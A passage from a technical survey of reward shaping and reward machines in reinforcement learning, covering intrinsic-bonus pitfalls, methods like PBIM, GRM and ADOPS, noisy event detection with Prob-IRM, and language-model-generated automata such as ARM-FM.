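A small change to the potential repairs both examples. Let it be 0.3 for each symbol the agent has seen in the episode so far, and zero when the episode ends. It then stays up after the agent leaves the gem, because the agent has still seen it. On the route past the gem, the added rewards are:

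| Action | Square reached | Potential afterwards | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gem | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 2 | Start | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| 3 | Empty | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| 4 | Goal | 0 | −0.3 |

With each step discounted as usual, these sum to zero, so the detour is again worth 0.729 and the direct route 0.9. In the task with the risk of death, the agent gains 0.3 at the gem and loses 0.3 when the episode ends, whether it has died or reached the goal. The totals return to 0.8 for the gem and 1 for the direct route.

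This repair needs more memory than DeepSynth gives its agent, since the policy's input has to include which symbols have already occurred. DeepSynth's networks receive only the screen and the automaton state. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player on the rope is in $q_3$ whether it climbed down the middle ladder first or jumped straight across. The same network has to learn a value for both cases, even though only the player that skipped the ladder can still earn the ladder's bonus.

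### The 2024 version of DeepSynth

The 2024 journal version has no such theorem and no longer cites the 1999 paper or Grześ's. Besides tying the bonus to new automaton states, Hasanbeig and colleagues now require $\eta$ to be strictly less than the extrinsic reward.

Neither change removes the counterexamples. Suppose the automaton moves to a new state on the gem and to another on the goal. The agent then collects the same two bonuses of 0.3, both below the task reward of 1, and the totals stay the same. Collecting the five gems also still earns more than reaching the goal if each gem leads to a new state, because the rule limits each bonus but not their sum.

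The change does help if the automaton ignores the gem. The detour then earns only $0.729 \times 1.3 \approx 0.948$, and the direct route is better. But DeepSynth's automata tend to include irrelevant events. Hasanbeig and colleagues explain in a footnote that the agent doesn't know the task, so every symbol it saw before a reward looks necessary to it. For example, one of their Minecraft tasks is to fetch wood and take it to a craft table, which needs an automaton with three states, but DeepSynth's had six.

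The new definition also has a problem with dead ends, automaton states from which the agent can no longer succeed. Hasanbeig and colleagues leave these out of the set of visited states, presumably so that the agent earns nothing for reaching them. Read literally, however, the formula rewards the agent on every step it spends in a dead end, because a state that never enters the visited set always counts as new. If the episode continued there, an agent with a bonus of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9 could collect a discounted total of 3 by staying.

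### Repaying any bonus at the last step

The potential of 0.3 per symbol works because the bonus depends on a short list of events. Many intrinsic rewards depend on the agent's whole training history and have no obvious potential. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert almost any of them. Their method, PBIM, gives the agent its intrinsic rewards as usual until the last step of the episode, then takes them all back. If $F_n$ is the intrinsic reward at step $n$ and the episode has $N$ steps, numbered from 0, the reward on the last step is

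$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n$$

The negative powers of $\gamma$ make the later deduction larger than the bonus, which offsets the discounting in between. In the corridor, the agent that fetched the gem loses $0.3/0.729 \approx 0.41$ when it reaches the goal. Its total is $0.3 + 0.729 \times (1 - 0.41) \approx 0.729$, as in the original task.

Forbes and colleagues prove that PBIM preserves the optimal policies if no intrinsic reward depends on actions the agent takes later. A first-visit bonus meets this condition because it depends only on what has already happened. Rewards for "empowerment" don't meet it because they measure how much influence the agent will have over its future.

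PBIM subtracts the accumulated bonuses at the end of the episode, and this timing can mislead an agent in training. If the bonuses are always positive, every episode ends with a large penalty, and the agent may learn that places it reaches late are bad, though in an exploration task these are often the places it should go. A normalized version of PBIM reduces the problem by subtracting the average intrinsic reward at each step before the last.

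Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM with and without normalization on a cliff-walking grid, where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off. The intrinsic reward was random network distillation (RND), in which one neural network is trained to predict the output of another, fixed network. The agent's reward is the prediction error, which is high in unfamiliar situations. The agent didn't need this reward on such a small grid. With plain RND, it kept exploring and never reached the goal, and PBIM without normalization also failed. With normalized PBIM, the agent did as well as one without any intrinsic reward.

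On a longer grid of 4 by 50 squares, normalized PBIM did significantly better than no intrinsic reward, and plain RND did not. But none of the agents learned a stable route, and most of their episodes still ended in a fall.

### Choosing when to repay

The repayment doesn't have to wait until the end. In their longer paper, Forbes and colleagues generalize PBIM to a family of methods called generalized reward matching (GRM):

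$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, m_{t,i}\, F_i$$

Here $m_{t,i}$ is the share of the bonus from step $i$ that the agent repays at step $t$. The shares for each bonus must sum to 1, and no repayment can come before its bonus. They prove that every method of this form preserves the optimal policies, and that every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving them can be written in this form.

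The experiments offset each bonus after a fixed delay of $D$ steps and offset any remaining bonuses at the end of the episode. With $D = 0$, each bonus is offset on the step the agent receives it, so it has no effect. With a very long delay, the method becomes PBIM.

Except on the last step, a one-step delay gives the potential that Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote down in 2021, with the subtraction done correctly. The agent earns 0.3 for reaching the gem and loses $0.3/0.9 \approx 0.33$ on the following step. This is safe, but like a potential that is high only on the coffee machine's square, it penalizes the agent for moving on.

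Forbes and colleagues compared delays in DoorKey, an 8-by-8 grid where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The task reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The intrinsic reward was $\alpha/n$ for the $n$th time in an episode that the agent was on a square, with separate counts for when it had the key and when it didn't. This is close to a first-visit bonus, except that repeat visits still earn a smaller reward.

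That remainder can make doing nothing worthwhile. With $\alpha = 0.025$ and a discount factor of 0.995, delaying a reward of 1 by one step reduces its value by 0.005. An agent that has just reached a new square receives 0.0125 for staying there one more step, so it gains by waiting. The table shows the results at this setting, with episodes of at most 640 steps.

| Intrinsic reward | Training steps to converge | Average steps to the goal |
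|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | – |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalized | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalized | did not converge | – |
| GRM, 10-step delay, normalized | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, 10-step delay, not normalized | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, 1-step delay, normalized | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| GRM, 1-step delay, not normalized | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

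With the plain bonus, the agent reached the goal, but its route was more than 70 percent longer than the best one in the table. Agents whose bonus was taken back after one or ten steps found much shorter routes. PBIM's route was still long, perhaps because its agent had not fully learned by the end of training that the bonuses brought no net gain. The results seem to come from one training run per method, with 16 copies of the agent running in parallel, so small differences between the rows mean little.

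With a weaker bonus and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent had less incentive to delay, and PBIM's advantage shrank. Training with the plain bonus converged after 1.46 million steps, compared with 1.67 million for normalized PBIM, and produced a route only about one step longer.

### What the agent loses

These repairs have a drawback, because an agent that has to give back a bonus has no long-term reason to collect it. Suppose that an agent in Montezuma's Revenge can reach the right ladder but has never found the key. A plain first-visit bonus keeps it going back to the ladder until it finds the key by chance. If it has to give the bonus back, going to the ladder is worth exactly zero, the same as standing still, so it has no reason to go there once it has learned this.

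A bonus that is later cancelled therefore guides the agent only while its value estimates are wrong. Forbes and colleagues see PBIM's long delay as an advantage because the agent takes longer to learn that the bonuses have no net value. But if the agent learns this before it finds the real reward, the guidance stops too early. They suggest that this is why PBIM learned more slowly with the weaker bonus.

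Montezuma's Revenge is a harder test because the agent needs guidance for so long. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, used RND there as the intrinsic reward and compared several ways of making it safe:

- **PBIM** never scored a point. An episode can be very long, and the repayment grows exponentially with the delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.3 earned 1,000 steps before the end costs about 6,950 on the last step. This result comes from one run of each version.
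- **GRM** worked best with a delay of one step, but in ten runs of each version its final scores were still significantly lower than with plain RND.
- **PIES**, a method from 2022, reduces the intrinsic reward to zero during training, here by the halfway point. The agent did well at first, but its score fell as the intrinsic reward ran out and never recovered.

PBIM fails partly because of how it takes back the bonus. With a potential of 0.3 for each symbol seen, the agent would instead lose 0.003 per step and 0.3 at the end for each symbol, regardless of episode length. This would remove the exploding penalty but not restore the lost incentive, since the bonus would still add nothing to the agent's total.

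### Correcting only the harmful rewards

The 2025 paper by Forbes and colleagues proposes ADOPS, a method that lets the agent keep part of its bonus. All potential-based methods make the total added reward independent of the agent's actions. This is stricter than necessary, because the optimal policy stays the same as long as no bonus lifts a worse action above the best one. ADOPS checks each action and changes its intrinsic reward only if the reward would change which action is best.

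To do this, the agent keeps separate estimates of its future extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. Let $Q_E$ be the extrinsic return expected after an action, and $V_E$ and $V_I$ the extrinsic and intrinsic returns expected from the current state. If an action is worse for the task ($Q_E < V_E$), ADOPS adds the following correction to its intrinsic reward $F$:

$$F_2 = \min\left(0,\; V_E - Q_E + V_I - \gamma V_I(s') - F - \varepsilon\right)$$

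where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number. The correction is zero if the action already looks worse in combined reward, and otherwise lowers the reward just enough to make it so. If an action is at least as good for the task, a similar formula raises its reward where necessary.

In the corridor, with perfect estimates, going left for the gem has $V_E = 0.9$ and $Q_E = 0.729$. The bonus at the goal is worth 0.27 from the start and 0.243 from the gem. The correction is

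$$0.9 - 0.729 + 0.27 - 0.9 \times 0.243 - 0.3 - \varepsilon \approx -0.078$$

so the agent still gets about 0.222 for the gem instead of 0.3. The detour is then worth just under 1.17, and the direct route wins by a hair. In the task with the risk of death, the gem's bonus falls only to 0.26.

This doesn't contradict the 1999 result that only potential-based rewards are safe in every task, because ADOPS calculates its corrections from estimates of each action's value in the task at hand.

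The guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are. Forbes and colleagues prove it for exact values, and for learning algorithms that never settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. Because the estimates are poor early in training, a variant called ADOPES starts with the uncorrected bonus and phases in the corrections.

Before the agent finds its first reward, it may expect no extrinsic reward from any action. No action then counts as worse for the task, so ADOPS never lowers a bonus. ADOPS can still raise the rewards of less promising actions to the current average, which weakens the bonus's guidance but doesn't remove it.

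In 20 runs each on Montezuma's Revenge, all versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES, and also higher than GRM. Only ADOPES beat plain RND by a statistically significant margin ($p = 0.038$). The experiment measured scores, so it doesn't show that any agent found the optimal policy. None of these papers tested a bonus taken from an automaton's alphabet.

### Bonuses and memory

The methods above mainly address the danger of a changed optimum, but an agent can also fail when the optimum stays the same. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen gave an example in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (August 2026). They trained agents with five kinds of recurrent network, which have memory, and one kind of network without it. Each agent received either no bonus or one of two bonuses that reset every episode and are not potential-based.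 NovelD gives a reward only the first time an observation occurs in an episode, and E3B gives a graded reward for novelty at every step.

In MysteryPath, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. The table shows success rates for some of the networks, averaged over ten runs. In the columns on the right, the agent also received a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path.

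| Network | Goal reward only | With NovelD | Progress reward | With NovelD | With E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 14% | 19% | 26% | 26% | 18% |
| RetNet | 16% | 53% | 75% | 78% | 61% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 59% | 67% | 82% | 65% |
| No memory | 6% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 1% |

When the only reward was at the goal, NovelD helped the networks with strong memory far more than it helped the LSTM, an older design. It didn't help the network without memory, because that network couldn't remember the parts of the path it discovered.

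The progress reward made the bonus less useful. E3B lowered the success rate of four of the five recurrent networks by 8 to 14 percentage points. NovelD did much less harm and helped GatedDeltaNet. This suggests that a bonus limited to first visits interferes less with a good task reward than one given at every step. But either slower learning or a changed optimum could lower the success rate, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

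The clearest result comes from a version with a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. A perfect agent never leaves the path, so the penalty doesn't change the best policy. Without a bonus, however, every network ended with a success rate of zero, because the agents learned to stay on known safe squares until time ran out. Either bonus stopped this and brought GatedDeltaNet's success rate back to 58 or 59 percent, even though NovelD's rewards averaged only 0.3 times the penalty. An agent that had learned to expect the bonus to be taken back later might not have left the safe squares, but nobody tested this.

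The effect was different in the other two environments. In one, the agent had to look at an object near the start and remember it at a distant junction. The LSTM scored 50 percent without a bonus, no better than chance, and 94 percent with NovelD. Remembering one object is easy, so the agent only needed a reason to look. In the other, the agent had to repeat a sequence of ten symbols shown on a fixed schedule. Neither bonus made a substantial difference, since there was nothing to explore.

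Malegaonkar and colleagues use reward machines to explain why these three tasks differ even though each can have a single reward at the end. For MysteryPath, a machine with one non-terminal state predicts the reward perfectly by outputting 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. This machine contains no information about the path, so the reward does not directly train the agent in what to remember. In the sequence task, any machine that predicts the reward has to store the whole sequence.

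This is a problem for bonuses tied to new automaton states, as in the 2024 version of DeepSynth. With the one-state machine for MysteryPath, the agent would earn no bonus before the goal. To guide exploration there, the automaton needs states that the task reward doesn't require. But in the corridor, a state of this kind made the agent go out of its way for a gem.

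## When events are detected wrongly, 2022 to 2026

Every reward described so far relies on a labelling function that never makes a mistake. This is a fair assumption on a grid, where the function only looks up the agent's square. But a robot has to detect events with cameras and other sensors, which sometimes miss events or report ones that didn't happen.

In the coffee task, one false detection is enough to make the agent fail. Suppose the agent starts at (4, 6) and moves down instead of left toward the coffee machine, and the detector wrongly reports coffee on the way. The learning method gives a bonus of 0.2 for picking up coffee.

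| Action | Square reached | True symbol | Detected symbol | Automaton state afterwards | Bonus | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | {} | {} | $u_0$ | none | none |
| down | (4, 5) | {} | {coffee} | $u_1$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | {office} | {office} | $u_A$ | 0 | 1 |

In $u_1$, the agent has learned to go to the office, so it arrives there without coffee. The reward machine still gives a reward of 1 for the delivery. With a correct detector, the agent would get no reward for the same two moves.

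No symbol leads from $u_1$ back to $u_0$, so the automaton never recovers from the error, and even a small error rate makes an error likely over a long episode. If the detector has a 1 percent chance of falsely reporting coffee at each step, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. In 500 steps it is over 99 percent. If the office detector is equally unreliable, the automaton will record a delivery in about 26 percent of 100-step episodes even if the agent never moves, because a false coffee report followed by a false office report is enough.

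A missed detection does less harm here, because if the detector overlooks a real visit to the coffee machine, the agent can step off the square and on again. For events that the agent must avoid, such as breaking a decoration, a miss hides a real failure and a false report ends a good episode.

False detections can also trigger first-visit bonuses. If each of eight propositions carries one bonus and has a 1 percent chance of being falsely reported at each step, an agent that stands still for 100 steps collects about five of the eight bonuses on average.

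### Why policy invariance doesn't help

The policy invariance theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies, even if the original reward is wrong. Suppose a poster of a coffee cup hangs next to the office and the detector always reports it as coffee. The agent can pass the poster and reach the office with its second action, for a return of 0.9, whereas a real delivery takes four actions and returns 0.729. A potential of $2/9$ in $u_1$ adds nothing to either return, so the shaped agent will also prefer the poster.

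The outcome is better if a person checks each delivery and gives the true reward, because then the agent gets nothing from the poster. But the agent can now be in the product state $(s, u_1)$ with or without coffee, so the reward is non-Markovian again. Shaping still doesn't change which policy is best, but the agent no longer has the memory it needs to act well.

### Estimating the automaton state

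Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) study this second case in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, which builds on a 2022 workshop paper. Their agent receives the true rewards during training but never sees the true labels. It has to estimate the automaton state from an imperfect detector.

They prove that the problem is equivalent to a partially observable MDP whose hidden state is the product state, and that the choice of detector doesn't affect the best achievable return. A detector computes its output from what the agent has already observed, so an ideal learner could do without one. In practice, a good detector makes learning much easier.

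An agent that cannot be sure of the automaton state can keep a belief, which gives each state a probability. Li and colleagues compare three ways to estimate the state:

- **Naive.** The agent treats the detector's best guess as the truth and moves the automaton accordingly.
- **Independent belief updating.** The detector gives a probability for each symbol, and the agent uses these to update its belief at every step.
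- **Temporal dependency modelling.** A recurrent network estimates the belief directly from the whole history.

Their main example is a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. It cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite, but it has an estimate of the chance of gold in each square. One square holds pyrite, although the robot gives it a 60 percent chance of gold. A naive robot digs there, concludes that it has gold and goes to the depot.

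Independent updating has a different flaw. Suppose the robot digs repeatedly on a square with an estimated 30 percent chance of gold. After $k$ digs, independent updating gives a belief of $1 - 0.7^k$ that the robot has gold, which is 51 percent after two digs and 97 percent after ten. But the square either holds gold or doesn't, so the belief should stay at 30 percent after any number of digs.

Li and colleagues also tested a driving task and a cleaning task with image observations. In the driving task, the agent has a forward-facing camera and must fetch a package without running a red light. In the cleaning task, it must leave a kitchen clean, but it cannot see which of three chores are already done until it enters. The table shows what the agents learned to do.

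| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | digs for pyrite and leaves | digs repeatedly on the same squares | digs on several squares |
| Traffic light | reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | does the chores | wanders about outside | does the chores |

The naive driver reverses because it cannot see the light while reversing. The light is red less than half the time, so the driver's best guess is always that it has broken no rule. In the kitchen task, each chore has a one in three chance of being done at the start. Independent updating treats every step outside the kitchen as a new one in three chance, so after ten steps its belief that any given chore is done reaches 98 percent. The naive agent succeeds in this task by luck, because its mistaken assumption that no chore is done leads it to go in and do them.

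These failures occurred even though the agents trained on the true rewards. Temporal modelling did about as well as an agent with perfect labels in all the tasks, while agents with a recurrent network but no reward machine made little progress. In a fourth task, where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, all three methods worked. The detector's output was uncertain only at the edge of the distance that counted as touching, and the agent could avoid that uncertainty by moving closer.

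Independent updating also cannot correct an earlier mistake. If the agent believes that it probably has coffee and then sees that its cup is empty, its belief in $u_1$ should fall to zero. But the update only moves probability along the automaton's transitions, and the only transition out of $u_1$ is the one for reaching the office. Li and colleagues prove that temporal modelling doesn't have this limitation.

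However, it needs more information. They trained the network on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour for each task, labelled with the true automaton states. In a long task, random behaviour might never reach the later states, so the network would have no examples of them. The other two methods need only a detector for individual events. In the driving task, GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, detected events nearly as well as a purpose-trained network.

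### From a sensor reading to a belief

Li and colleagues assume that the reward machine is known. Parać and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM (Probabilistic Induction of Reward Machines), also learns the machine from unreliable labels. The same team had published a simpler version, limited to grids and Q-tables, in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024).

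Prob-IRM begins by working out how far to trust each detection. Suppose the coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time, both when coffee is present and when it is absent, and the 108-square grid has two coffee machines. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a detection is real is

$$\frac{0.99 \cdot \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \cdot \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \cdot \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, the sensor correctly reports coffee 198 times and falsely reports it 106 times. About a third of its coffee reports are false because the agent is rarely at a coffee machine.

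Prob-IRM then updates its belief over automaton states independently at each step. If $b_t(u)$ is the belief in state $u$ and $P_t(\sigma)$ is the probability of symbol $\sigma$ at that step, the new belief in $u'$ is the total probability of all the ways to get there:

$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u,\,\sigma \,:\, \delta(u,\sigma) = u'} b_t(u)\, P_t(\sigma)$$

After one coffee detection, the agent assigns a probability of about 0.35 to $u_0$ and 0.65 to $u_1$. The policy receives these probabilities along with the environment state.

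### Learning the machine from weighted traces

Methods for inducing an automaton from noise-free labels look for one that fits every trace. With noisy labels, such an automaton would also fit the sensor's mistakes. Prob-IRM allows the learned machine to leave some traces unexplained, but applies a penalty for doing so.

Prob-IRM first turns each noisy trace into ten ordinary ones by sampling every event with its estimated probability. Suppose the agent has delivered coffee, and the coffee and office detections each have a probability of 0.9. If no other events appear, on average 81 percent of the samples contain both events in order, 9 percent only the office, 9 percent only coffee and 1 percent neither. All carry the label "success", because Prob-IRM assumes that the agent always learns the true outcome of an episode.

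ILASP, the rule-learning program that ISA uses, then looks for the reward machine that minimizes the sum of two terms. One grows with the size of the machine, and the other adds a penalty for each trace the machine gets wrong, with larger penalties for traces that occur more often in the samples. On these successes alone, a machine that requires only the office would score better than the correct one, because it accepts 90 percent of the samples and the correct machine accepts 81 percent. Unfinished episodes in which the agent visited the office without coffee count against it, because it would wrongly accept them as successes.

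Prob-IRM makes two adjustments to keep rare but informative traces from being lost. It gives successes, dead ends and unfinished episodes equal total weight. Without this, the first machine in the coffee task encoded only the need to avoid decorations, because a random agent breaks them far more often than it delivers coffee. Prob-IRM also generates traces from the previous machine, at a quarter of the usual weight, because a trained agent follows much the same route every time and stops producing evidence about other routes.

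### When to learn a new machine

JIRP and ISA replace their automaton after a single contradiction, but with noisy labels any trace might contradict a correct machine. Prob-IRM instead computes an error, the negative log of the probability the machine assigned to what happened. If the agent delivers coffee and its final belief in $u_A$ is 0.9, the error is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$, compared with about 2.3 for a belief of 0.1. When the average error since the machine last changed exceeds 0.6, Prob-IRM runs ILASP again.

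The agent waits for a minimum number of episodes between changes and adopts the new machine only if ILASP scores it better than the old one. It then starts its policy from scratch. Parac and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 2 and found little difference, which they credit mainly to the score check.

### Rewards computed from the belief

The shaping reward has the usual form, but the potential is now an average over the automaton states, weighted by the belief:

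$$\tilde\Phi(b) = \sum_u b(u)\,\Phi(u), \qquad F = \gamma\tilde\Phi(b_{t+1}) - \tilde\Phi(b_t)$$

A doubtful event earns less than a certain one. With potentials of 2 in $u_0$ and 3 in $u_1$, and $\gamma = 0.99$, a coffee pickup that is certain to be real would earn 0.97, while one that is 65 percent likely to be real would earn about 0.62.

Prob-IRM computes the task reward from the belief in the same way. The agent receives the increase in its belief in $u_A$ minus the increase in its belief in the rejecting state. If it goes to the office after one uncertain coffee detection, and the office sensor is reliable, it receives 0.65 whether or not it has coffee. Prob-IRM has access to whether the episode actually succeeded, but uses this only to evaluate the machine and end the episode. Shaping can therefore at best preserve the optimal policy for this belief-based reward.

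The potential is ISA's shortest-path version, and it has the same problems at the end of an episode. If the rejecting state had a potential of about minus a million, as in ISA, a 0.1 percent belief that the agent had broken a decoration would lower the potential by about 1,000.

### How well Prob-IRM works

Parac and colleagues tested the method on three office tasks, each on five sets of ten random maps, and three water world tasks, each with five random seeds. They compared it with ISA, with Recurrent PPO, which has a recurrent network instead of a reward machine, and with an agent that had a correct handcrafted reward machine but the same noisy sensors.

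The experiments used three noise levels, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Each level is the probability that a detection is real, not the sensor's accuracy at each step. On a grid with two coffee machines, a level of 0.8 corresponds to a sensor that errs on only about 0.5 percent of steps, but it still falsely detects coffee in about 38 percent of 100-step episodes. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the task that required coffee and mail in either order, where the sensors for both were noisy.

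| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | solved | good only without noise | not reliably solved |
| Coffee and mail, then office | solved | good only without noise | not solved |
| A, B, C, D in order | solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | good only without noise | not solved |
| Red, green, blue | solved | good only without noise | much slower |
| Red before green, blue at any time | solved | worse with noise | slower but solved |
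| Red, green, blue, cyan | solved | failed even without noise | no progress |

Prob-IRM usually ended up performing close to the handcrafted machine but took longer, since it had to learn its machine first. ISA's failure on the last task is weak evidence about how it handles noise, because Parac and colleagues suspect the cause was their training set-up, which gave ISA many contradictory traces at once and made its search time out.

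The weaker result at 0.8 on the third task came from one difficult seed, but longer sequences were harder in general. With sensors at 0.8, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, somewhat worse with four and very badly with five. If each event in a sampled trace has a 0.8 chance of being right, half the samples are correct for three events but only a third for five. The search for a machine also became slow, taking 27 percent of the running time on average and up to 75 percent for the four-place task at 0.8.

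The 2024 experiments tested higher noise levels. Parać and colleagues could train agents on the coffee task even with half of all detections false, provided only the first sensor was noisy. When all the relevant sensors were noisy, training at that level didn't finish within 24 hours, and they put the practical limit at about 0.75.

### What the ablations found

Removing the shaping reward from Prob-IRM slowed learning on the coffee task and slightly lowered the final returns. The 2024 version depended more on shaping, especially at high noise. Parać and colleagues explained that shaping makes an agent act more decisively on a wrong machine, which exposes the error sooner. The newer version collects more traces before it learns its first machine, so it needs shaping less.

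Parac and colleagues attribute the faster learning to rewards for partial progress. However, in their example machine for the coffee task, $u_0$ and $u_1$ have the same potential, so picking up coffee earns no more than waiting. Either the learned machines differed from this example or something else sped up learning, such as the penalty for breaking decorations.

When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, Prob-IRM outperformed the handcrafted machine. Small probabilities of false coffee and office detections add up over an episode, and the agent stops once its belief in the terminal states reaches one half. With the handcrafted machine, the agent often stopped before finishing the task. The learned machine moved probability towards $u_A$ more slowly. A machine that describes the task perfectly is therefore not always the best one to use with unreliable sensors.

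Another experiment replaced the belief with a cut-off. At a noise level of 0.8, every detection has the same probability of being real, so a cut-off of 0.7 accepts them all and a cut-off of 0.9 rejects them all. The agent with the 0.7 cut-off did well, while the one with the 0.9 cut-off learned nothing. Belief updating avoids the need to choose a cut-off, but the success of the 0.7 cut-off suggests that an agent can cope with this much noise without a belief.

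The most realistic test used classifiers trained on data from 1,000 random episodes. Their F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections, averaged 0.95 for mail but 0.59 for decorations. Neither Prob-IRM nor the handcrafted machine reached the best return, and Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handcrafted machine.

### Limits of Prob-IRM

Prob-IRM has the flaw that Li and colleagues found in independent updating. In Parac and colleagues' example, an agent walks into a wall and stays on the coffee machine's square. Its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues saw little effect from this flaw in their experiments. A recurrent network could correct the belief, but training one would require the true labels that Prob-IRM is meant to do without.

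The learned machine can also leave out a necessary event. For example, ISA's can leave out the coffee event when the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine. Noise might even help here, because a missed coffee detection makes the coffee and office events look less closely linked.

Finally, Prob-IRM may never settle on one machine. Suppose the agent succeeds by visiting either A or B, the penalties for ignoring traces total 10, and an extra transition adds a penalty of 6. If the two kinds of trace are equally common, ignoring one kind adds only 5, so ILASP learns a machine that recognises only A. When visits to B become common enough, it switches to a machine for B, and later back. Each switch needs more new traces than the last, about 500 million by the hundredth, so Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice.

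### Conditions on observations

All these methods start from an existing detector. In *Visual Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and colleagues instead trained one from images and rewards, using a known automaton. Their network couldn't tell a gem from a pickaxe, because the agent could collect them in either order for the same rewards.

In the symbolic reward machines of Krug and Neider, each transition carries a condition on the observation itself, so there is no separate detector. On a continuous version of the office grid, the transition from $u_0$ to $u_1$ could have the condition $3 \le x < 4$ and $6 \le y < 7$, which describes the coffee machine's square. For any state and observation, exactly one condition must hold, so the next state is always determined.

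If the machine is known, the algorithm QSRM updates the Q-values of every machine state after each step, as QRM does. QSRM and QRM produce identical results when run with the same random seeds. LSRM uses a solver to learn the machine from wrong reward predictions, as the exact version of JIRP does. The user can supply the possible conditions or only a template, such as a box with unknown edges, in which case the solver also finds the edges.

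In one test, the agent had to visit two offices in order and return to the start, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. LSRM found optimal policies on the ordinary grid and good ones on the continuous version, where the edges of one learned box were within about 0.002 of the true edges. It also did well on a hill-climbing task where a car had to reach the right-hand peak, stop in the valley and then reach the left-hand peak.

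These machines work with standard environments, which output only an observation and a reward, but their conditions must still be able to express the relevant events. A box works well for coordinates, but no simple range of pixel values describes a rope in Montezuma's Revenge. The tests also gave a reward at every stage, so they don't show whether LSRM could find a machine when the only reward comes at the end.

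Detection errors are still possible. If the agent is at $x = 4.1$ and its position sensor reads 3.9, the condition for the coffee machine can hold and the reward machine moves to $u_1$, just as it would after a false label. LSRM has no equivalent of Prob-IRM's penalties and requires the predicted rewards to match exactly, so it would treat the resulting mismatch as evidence about the task and try to fit the reward machine to the sensor's error.

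## Automata written by language models, 2024 to 2026

Almost all the methods so far need a person to decide which events matter. Hasanbeig and colleagues edited DeepSynth's alphabet by hand, and Prob-IRM cannot learn a machine until somebody provides a sensor for each proposition. Since 2024, researchers have tried to get the alphabet from a language model instead, because it has already learned, for example, that a key opens a locked door.

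*Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt. It prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as an expert on American traffic rules and explain how to turn right at an intersection, then used further prompts to turn the answer into an automaton with propositions, states and transitions. The automaton only suggests which traces might earn a reward, and the method uses it to narrow a JIRP-like search for the real reward machine. If the agent earns a positive reward for a trace that the automaton rejects, the method adds the trace to the prompt and requests a new automaton. After a fixed number of requests, it continues without the language model. In two case studies, the method sped up convergence by 30 percent.

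The check relies on the environment's reward, so it cannot detect a mistake until the agent has found a reward. It also misses automata that accept too many traces. An automaton that accepted every trace would pass the check without helping the agent.

### ARM-FM: reward machines and detectors as code

Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, gave the language model a larger role. A foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) receives a description of the task and a picture of the environment. It writes a reward machine, along with a short Python function to detect each event and a sentence describing each automaton state. A second model criticises the draft and the first revises it, for several rounds. A person can replace the second model in any round.

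In DoorKey, a grid task, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model wrote this machine:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | has key | $u_1$ | 0.2 |
| $u_1$ | door is open | $u_2$ | 0.3 |
| $u_1$ | no longer has key | $u_0$ | −0.2 |
| $u_2$ | at goal | $u_3$ | 1.0 |

The agent receives these rewards in addition to the environment's reward for reaching the goal. The function for "has key" checks the simulator's memory to see what the agent is carrying. This avoids camera errors but works only where a program can read the environment's internal state.

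Castanyer and colleagues trained DQN with these machines and compared it with plain DQN, DQN with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself. DQN with the machine did best on DoorKey grids of every size, and its performance levelled off after about 300,000 steps. On three harder tasks with more keys, doors or obstacles, it earned nearly the maximum reward, while the other agents made no progress. Each result is an average of three runs.

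The 3D test was a world modelled on Minecraft, where the environment gives a reward only for mining a diamond. The agent first has to gather wood, stone and iron. Within 10 million steps, an agent trained with the generated machine consistently completed the sequence, and the same agent without it made minimal progress. The machine's rewards are 0.25 for wood, 0.5 for stone, 0.75 for iron and 1.25 for the diamond, but the last three are attached to transitions that the machine doesn't have. As published, it would give a reward only for wood, so the agent presumably trained on a corrected version.

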